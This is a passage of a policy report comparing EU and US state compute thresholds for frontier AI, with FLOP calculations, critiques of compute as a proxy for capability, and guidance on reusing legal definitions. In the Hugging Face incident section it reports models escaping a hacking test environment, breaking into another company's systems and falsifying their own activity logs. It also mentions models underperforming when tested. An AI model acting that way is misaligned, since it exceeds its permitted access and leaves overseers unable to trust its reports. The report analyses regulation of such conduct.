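| Computation | EU, for the 10²⁵ presumption | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
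| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general principle, though not named | Counts |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Does not count | Not addressed |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not addressed |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not addressed |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Does not count | Not addressed |
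| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Counts | Not addressed, except for a "preceding foundation model" |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | Does not count | Not addressed |

These EU rules apply to the test for systemic risk. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and for that threshold the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

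#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives scores for them and adjusts its parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from the result takes about six more. Suppose a developer has pre-trained a model with 405 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then puts it through reinforcement learning on 20 trillion tokens of its own answers:

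Learning: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Writing: 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is about 8.7 × 10²⁵ if only the learning counts, which is below the states' threshold, but about 1.03 × 10²⁶ if writing the answers counts too, which is above it. The statutes count computing for "reinforcement learning", and the more natural reading includes both, since the model can't learn from answers it hasn't written. But no provision settles the point. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data also supports counting both in the EU, where this model is over the threshold either way.

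#### Synthetic data and distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which a parent with a trillion parameters wrote 5 trillion. The parent itself took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The student's total depends on how much of this history counts:

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Threshold passed |
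|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Also the parent's writing, 2 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹²) = 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| Also the parent's own training | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | EU and the states |

The EU's rule gives the middle total if the developer keeps the parent's text private. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the presumption no longer applies, even though the student model is the same. The Commission treats published text differently because a provider that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which text a model generated.

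Under the state statutes, the lowest total is the most likely reading, since they mention only the training of the model itself and of any model it builds on. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed this provision, so New York's law is now as unclear about distillation as California's.

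The states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Developers nearly always train with floating-point numbers, but they often run finished models with integers because it is cheaper. A provider could therefore argue that some of the operations the parent model used to generate text don't count toward the EU's total. That reading would defeat the purpose of the Commission's rule, but the guidelines don't exclude it.

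#### Another company's model

The laws differ more when a second company continues the training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another fine-tunes it with a further 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under California's law, the result is a frontier model because the total includes the original run. But the second company probably isn't a frontier developer, since the definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the company used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company probably would have duties in the EU, because it used more than a third of the original compute and so, by the Commission's criterion, becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

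An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have reached this company too. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model, whoever made it, if the original model had cost more than $100 million in compute and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 contains no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

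This leaves a gap. If the first company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the second added 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, so on the natural reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report on it. In the EU, the first company would remain responsible because its model was already far above 10²⁵ FLOP.

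Illinois law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run. A court could therefore read the definition to cover a small firm that briefly fine-tunes a published frontier model. Legislators probably did not intend that, especially since they modelled the law on California's.

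### Three models under each test

The table applies the tests to three models, using the estimate of six operations per parameter per token and leaving out any later training.

| Test | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
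| AI Act: systemic risk | Not presumed; designation possible | Presumed; provider can contest | Presumed; provider can contest |
| California SB 53: frontier model | No | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act: frontier model | No | No | Yes, if linked to the state |
| Illinois SB 315: frontier model | No | No | Yes |
| Researcher in late 2026 | No | No, though yes in 2024 | Depends on its results |

The figures for the two smaller models come from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024. Meta presented the 405-billion-parameter version as the first openly available frontier model, which was a fair description then, but newer models have far surpassed it. A researcher would therefore have called it frontier in 2024 but would no longer do so. The EU presumes that a model of this size has systemic risk, while California has never treated it as frontier.

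A provider that notified the Commission of a similar model today would have a good case for an exception, because the model's benchmark scores would be far below the best. Its compute, nearly four times the threshold, counts against the provider, but compute becomes a weaker sign of a model's rank as more developers reach that scale. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

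The largest model qualifies as frontier under all the laws, but a researcher would want to see test results first. Training on this scale is still rare enough to suggest a leading model, though it doesn't guarantee one, because poor data or outdated methods can waste a great deal of compute.

The calculation also assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many models of this size do not. If this one used only 50 billion at a time, its training would take

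6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly less than the figure for the smallest model in the table. The model would then be below every threshold, but whether a researcher considered it frontier would still depend on its results. Someone who knows only that a model has a trillion parameters therefore can't tell whether it counts as a frontier model in California.

Even with all the parameters in use, the largest model is close enough to the states' threshold for measurement error to matter. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which here means anything from 8.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it includes the states' threshold, and the state laws don't specify a margin of error or a method of estimation. A developer in this position has to choose its own method and should keep a record of it in case an attorney general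 later calculates a different total.

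## What happens when a compute threshold stands in for capability

Legislators use compute thresholds to identify the most capable models because they have no direct measure of capability that they trust. This works only while the models that take the most compute are also the most capable. In 2025 and 2026, some developers built models at or near the frontier with less compute than California's threshold, and the best-known AI incident of 2026 fell outside the state's law.

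### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so duties can begin while there is still time to plan tests and protect the weights. The compute figure also doesn't depend on the testers' skill or on whether the model underperforms when it detects a test.

Compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, while 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. California's revenue test exempts more small developers, since most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

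SB 53 includes standards for judging a threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When California's Department of Technology reviews the term "frontier model" each year, it must aim for definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify.

Compute meets the first two aims better than the third. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The Carnegie Endowment cites outside analysts who thought a few models already exceeded it in October 2025. Brookings was wrong about the distance, since Meta's 405-billion-parameter model of 2024 was trained with more than a third of the threshold amount of compute. But both organisations could only estimate which models the law covered.

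The larger problem is that compute predicts capability well only if training methods stay the same. Suppose a certain capability takes C₀ operations to reach today, and better methods make training g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model would take 10²⁶ operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after three. An equally capable successor to a model that California's law covers today would therefore fall outside the law within about a year.

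Governor Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶.

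### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment observed that its models fell below California's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, this took

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, yet the model competed with the leading American models of its time.

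American developers also had models below the threshold. In a statement that Willison (2025) published in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less compute than that. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs did not grow much.

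According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. A figure for pre-training alone could have left out a large part of the total that SB 53 counts.

The disclosure doesn't show that every leading model is below the threshold. McCandlish said "most", and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. By Nesov's rough calculation, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods developed since then make training about three times more efficient, an equally capable model would now take 10²⁶ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a model as capable as one year's strongest could be trained with less compute than the threshold the next year.

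Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it wants legislators to lower the threshold. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure gives competitors useful information, and he expects a lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Anthropic also knows its own training figures, so its disclosure is better evidence than outsiders' estimates.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it has to comply with California's SB 53 as a frontier developer. Most of the law still doesn't cover its smaller models, because the risk framework, the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents all concern frontier models. A company might have one model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that mainly its own staff use, and sell another trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to millions of people. California would require no transparency report for the second model,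 even if it were more capable than every competing model, while the EU would presume that both have systemic risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

During an internal test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of that office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

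SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its "frontier models", and "threshold" could refer to either definition. An incident can fall outside this requirement because it was the wrong kind of event or because the model was trained with too little compute. Published accounts disagree about which reason applied.

#### The definition of "critical safety incident"

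Most accounts from the summer focus on what kind of event must be reported. KQED explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), similarly refers to incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

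These summaries leave out part of the definition. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
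| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The rule on deception doesn't require any harm. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deception of the developer. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had not asked them to leave the test environment or attack another company. On a natural reading, the exclusion therefore does not apply to everything that happened during the test.

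Some evidence of deception appeared later in August. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but it also requires a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings.

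#### The definition of "frontier model"

According to 凤凰网, McCandlish instead said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. All four kinds of critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, so if OpenAI's models had used 10²⁶ operations or fewer, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, however serious it was.

A remark by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan at the August hearing gives this some support. She said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. This makes more sense if she meant the compute threshold, because a company can't meet a threshold for incidents before it has had an incident. Mission Local, however, took her to mean the thresholds for an incident report.

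The officials' public explanations therefore rely on the definition of "critical safety incident", while McCandlish's relies on the definition of "frontier model". Both could be right, because a reportable incident has to meet both definitions. The incident falls outside three of the four categories of critical safety incident, but arguably fits the one on deception. If McCandlish is right that the models were not frontier models, none of the categories would apply, and a wider definition of "incident" would not by itself have made this one reportable. Only OpenAI can say how much compute its models took.

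State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill defined safety incidents more broadly, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. But it also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered these models either if they were below it.

#### How the rule could change

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis of September 2025, limiting reportable incidents largely to those that result in actual harm. The final law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

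OpenAI itself has since asked for changes to SB 53, as Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) listed which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

California published its own proposals on 18 November in a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations. Under these, the state would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power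 to order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

Wider incident reporting would address the gap in the definition of "critical safety incident". Another recommendation, that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", might address the gap in the definition of "frontier model". Taken literally, that phrase would remove the compute threshold for those standards and cover thousands of small firms. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", so a bill would still need a way to determine which models are powerful.

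### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point, according to McCandlish. In June 2026 it proposed a lower one. Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published, rules would apply to a developer that meets two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

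Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats these limits and asks for stronger duties than California's, including independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold is too low. In an October post, he criticized a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. In the post's opening, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepts that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies". He predicts that the bill will "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

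David Sacks criticised the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. In his view, it would protect large companies from competition because they can absorb the costs more easily than small developers.

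#### How far below the frontier it is

10²⁷ FLOP may be accurate for the largest models. But four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish disclosed that some models that had advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below what those models used, not 100 times. Raising the threshold to nearly 10²⁷ would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

#### Whether it reaches start-ups

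Anthropic's answer is the financial test. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $40 million a year and spends $200 million on research. It exceeds the compute threshold but neither financial limit, so the rules don't apply to it. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with US state governments, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold".

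WIRED doubts this because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital and a few promising start-ups could arguably reach the limits. The doubt is reasonable, but it does little to support Sacks's objection. A young company that spends $1.1 billion a year on research has little in common with the small firms he wants to protect, and it can afford a safety team.

The EU uses the same threshold without a revenue test, but those who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

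Sacks has a better argument about what will happen "eventually". As chips become cheaper, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP will become routine for many firms, and coverage will depend almost entirely on the financial limits. If those limits stay fixed while the market grows, an ordinary software company could earn $500 million from AI features, train one mid-sized model and face rules meant for frontier laboratories. Legislators could avoid this by raising the financial limits over time. Raising the compute threshold instead would bring back the problem of capable models that fall below it.

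#### How long it would last

A lower threshold only postpones that problem. If efficiency improves g times a year, a threshold k times lower stays useful for an extra

ln k / ln g years

If efficiency triples each year, it takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall tenfold. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take one year. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was already below 10²⁵ floating-point operations in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that legislators may later want a capability-based threshold.

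### What other tests would catch and miss

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, compares thresholds based on the developer (such as number of employees), the cost of the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as benchmark results) and its impact (such as number of users). The report finds compute the most attractive measure of cost but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also recommends that legislators plan for replacing a measure that stops working, not just for changing the threshold's value.

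Cravath (2026), a law firm's paper, adds a model's parameter count and its uses to the list of alternatives to FLOP. Parameter count is a poor substitute because many large models use only a small share of their parameters on each token.

The table applies several tests to four invented models. In this example, all except the mediocre one could carry out a serious cyberattack, and the large company earns $10 billion a year from AI and spends more than $1 billion on research.

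| Test | Leading model, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, large company | Mediocre model, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, large company | Strong model, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, start-up | Efficient model, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
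| Dangerous capability found in tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than a tenth of the largest training run, if that is 10²⁷ FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |

The threshold of 10²⁶ gives the wrong answer in all four cases. The examples are extreme, so they don't show how often each error happens, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that models like the one in the first column are common.

#### Measured capability

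A capability test is the only test in the table that separates the dangerous models from the harmless one, but it also has the most practical problems. The result comes late, and a developer that wants to avoid duties has a reason not to test thoroughly. Someone also has to choose the tests and passing scores and replace them as models improve.

Pretraining loss is one possible measure that is available earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as the model improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's loss figures in response, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

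Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it would capture improvements that a FLOP count misses. But as Kaplan explains, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer system, so a legislator who replaced compute with loss would still be using a proxy for capability.

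#### Spending and developer size

Financial tests are easier to verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. They can also cover everything a company builds, including efficient models and models it never releases. California's legislature is now considering a bill that uses such a test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose authors advised one of the bill's sponsors, the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

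Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet. Both tests miss the two start-ups in the table. The California expert group was sceptical of general measures of a developer's size because a young AI company can build an influential model with few employees, while a huge company in another industry may build only trivial ones. Such measures will become less reliable if dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reach. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would cost under $5 million at the speed and price assumed earlier.

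Tests based on the number of users work only after a model is released, and they would miss models that a company keeps for its own staff. Such a test would not have covered the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

#### A line that moves with the frontier

Whether a moving threshold fixes outdated numbers depends on what it follows. A threshold tied to the largest known training run limits the number of companies with duties, but it does not track danger. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of that run. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶, the same as California's. When someone completes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁷. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the law misses more such models each year.

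A threshold could instead follow capability. Each year, a regulator would find the least compute anyone had used to build a model within a set distance of the best model's capability, and place the threshold just below that figure. The threshold would then fall as methods improved. The regulator would need reliable capability scores and companies' training compute figures, which most companies don't publish. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since a model that was outside the rules when training began might be covered by the time it was finished.

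The regulator would also have to keep older models covered until tests showed they were safe, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when better ones exist.

#### Combining the tests

The EU already combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models below it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this broader scope with the higher thresholds common in US bills. Designation could cover the efficient start-up model in the table, but only if someone noticed that model.

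A law could also use compute only to decide which models a developer has to test. Suppose every model above 10²⁴ FLOP needed a basic test for dangerous capabilities, and developers had further duties only for models that showed them. This would catch all three dangerous models in the table and exempt the mediocre one from further duties. It would also make many more developers pay for tests, including some that build ordinary models, so Sacks's concern about fixed costs would apply more strongly than it does to Anthropic's proposal. Public funding for tests could reduce that burden. California has recently passed laws on independent organisations that assess AI models and on a registry of AI auditors, but it would still have to decide who pays them.

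The Department of Technology's first recommendations on California's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. Under the review criteria, a test should be simple, give an answer early and be verifiable by outsiders. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests. The legislature could make compute much easier to verify by requiring developers to report their training compute to the state in confidence. The department could then check how many leading models the threshold misses without waiting for companies to volunteer the figures.

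## Carrying a term from one document to another

People who work with AI rules often move a term from one document to another. A policy analyst cites a study in a submission to a regulator, a legislator borrows another country's definition, or a company complies with a law by reusing paperwork it prepared for a standard. Each can copy every word correctly and still make a false claim, because the term may apply to different things in the two documents.

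### Four steps

1. **Find the version and the date.** Someone who relies on the AI Act as published in 2024 will think that the rules for credit scoring and recruitment software began to apply in August 2026. The 2026 amendment moved that date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.
2. **Find what the definition triggers.** It may start a legal duty, decide which studies a survey covers, or only fix a vocabulary. Until you know this, you can't tell which differences in wording matter.
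3. **Test both definitions on two or three borderline cases.** A popular chatbot is a poor test, since almost every definition covers it. An old model that took a great deal of compute is a better one, as is an efficient new model or a large model that does only one job.
4. **Keep the term, qualify it or replace it.** Keep it if both definitions sort the cases alike. If they disagree only about cases that your claim doesn't concern, a qualifier such as "frontier model, as SB 53 defines it" is enough. If the disagreement would change the claim, drop the term and describe the things you mean.

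The third step also shows which differences you can ignore. The draft European standard on AI risk management copies the Act's definition of "AI system" but changes "may exhibit adaptiveness" to "can exhibit". Writers of standards reserve "may" for permission, so the change preserves the meaning and does not affect how any borderline case is classified.

Drafters must also choose whether to copy a definition or refer to it. Congress copied the OECD's 2019 wording, so US law still contains a definition that the OECD replaced in 2023. Referring to the OECD's definition "as amended" would have kept the statute up to date, but also let an outside body change US law. Copying is usually safer, provided someone checks the original from time to time.

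For a company that has to comply with a law, the law's own definition decides, whatever vocabulary its engineers use.

### Rewriting a finding about frontier models

Suppose a study concludes that "frontier models can exploit most software vulnerabilities". In January 2026, the researchers took the five language models that scored highest on a public benchmark, gave each one a tool for running code, and tested it on 100 known vulnerabilities. A policy analyst now wants to cite the study as evidence about "models covered by the AI Act".

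| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Vulnerabilities exploited | AI Act: systemic risk | SB 53: frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | 71 | Presumed | Yes |
| B | 6 × 10²⁵ | 68 | Presumed | No |
| C | 4 × 10²⁵ | 62 | Presumed | No |
| D | 8 × 10²⁴ | 57 | Not presumed, but possible | No |
| E | Not published | 44 | Unknown | Unknown |

The analyst first checks the dates. The study defines "frontier" as the top five models in January 2026, and some of those have probably dropped out of the top five since. The Act's presumption about them hasn't changed, because it depends on their training compute, which is the same as before.

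The terms also have different consequences. In the study, "frontier" is used only to select a sample. "Covered by the AI Act" is ambiguous, because providers of all general-purpose models have to document them, but only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess dangers such as cyberattacks. The analyst is writing about cyberattacks, so the relevant models are those with systemic risk.

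Two borderline cases show that the study's group and the Act's group each include models that the other may leave out. Model D was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume that it has systemic risk, although its capabilities may still qualify it. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model of 2024 is above that threshold, but the researchers didn't test it, and it might exploit only ten of the vulnerabilities. The study therefore can't support a claim about all models with systemic risk.

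So the analyst should replace the term. An accurate version would be: "In January 2026, three language models presumed under the AI Act to have systemic risk each exploited between 62 and 71 of 100 known vulnerabilities when researchers gave them a tool for running code."

This version is clumsier than the original, but each addition has a purpose. "Presumes" allows for a provider that has successfully contested the classification. The tool is mentioned because the researchers tested a small system built around each model. "Three" shows how little evidence there is. The wording would still hold if the compute figures were somewhat wrong, since model C would be at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if its true figure were 30% lower.

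Compute figures for the models are often missing. The analyst could then write only that the researchers tested the five best models of the time, and that the Act probably presumes systemic risk for some of them. For a Californian audience, the study supports a claim about one model.

The rewritten sentence still doesn't show that hacking by these models is a systemic risk as the Act defines it. To show that, the analyst would need results from weaker models. If a model from 2024 exploited 60 of the same vulnerabilities, the danger would hardly be specific to the most advanced models. The case would be much stronger if the older model exploited only ten.

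### Two definitions of risk

Companies face the same problem when their certificates use one vocabulary and their duties are written in another. The most important example is the word "risk". ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2022) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the vocabulary concerns risks that organisations face. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), part of the AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

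Suppose a company sells recruitment software that wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. Its managers see a 1% yearly chance of a €500,000 lawsuit, which is an expected loss of €5,000 a year, while preventing the error would cost €50,000 a year. If they consider only profits, the risk is small and not worth fixing. Under the Act, the company has to consider the nearly certain harm to those 200 people, even if they are unlikely to sue.

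If a company made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, ISO's definition would also cover the 200 rejections. But the company would choose whether to include them, and it could weigh them against a good effect such as faster hiring.

The Act's definition matches the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards. The clash is therefore partly between two traditions within ISO, one for managing organisations and one for making safe products. A Commission official drew this contrast in a May 2024 webinar (European Commission, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, 2024).

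#### What the Joint Research Centre found

At the same webinar, Josep Soler Garrido of the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) presented an analysis of ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems. He gave the definition of risk as an example of how the standards differ from the Act. He also found that they focus more on organisations than on products, contain few firm requirements and do not cover some of the Act's technical requirements.

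The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published after the Act was adopted, advises that European standards should protect individuals' health, safety and rights, and suggests using standards for other EU product-safety laws as a reference. It adds that a document containing only guidance can't give a company the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it couldn't give that presumption however good its definition of risk was.

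#### What the European standards bodies wrote

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO text in full, under agreements that the European Commission describes in its FAQ. They adopted the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 this way, but for risk they wrote a new draft standard, prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces much of the May 2026 text. The draft takes its definition of "AI system" from the Act and its definition of "risk" from Guide 51, and it states that the standard is not for managing risks faced by organisations. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels.

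This settles the definition of risk, but that definition relies on "harm", which the Act doesn't define. The drafters started from Guide 51 and added interference with fundamental rights. Interference counts as harm even if it causes no damage, such as when someone reads your personal data without permission. The drafters also removed damage to property and the environment, except where it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

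That exception creates an ambiguity about property damage. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property, but gives "harm" a narrower meaning. If a warehouse robot burns down an empty building, the fire meets the Act's definition but may not meet the draft's. A provider should follow the Act and report the fire.

#### Where the work stands

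The drafting committee finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN submitted the draft to its members for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, and the wording can change before then. Publication on that date would leave about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission would still have to assess the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

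Standardisation is further along for quality management. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard's October 2025 draft (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) has no normative references, which are other standards that a user must also follow. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, Smith describes this as deliberate and explains that an ISO standard gains legal effect under the Act only through a harmonised standard that refers to it.

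A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has useful evidence of good management but no presumption of conformity. The draft includes a table that matches its clauses to those of 42001, which should save some work. It also has separate clauses for risks to the working of the quality system and risks that arise in making the product.

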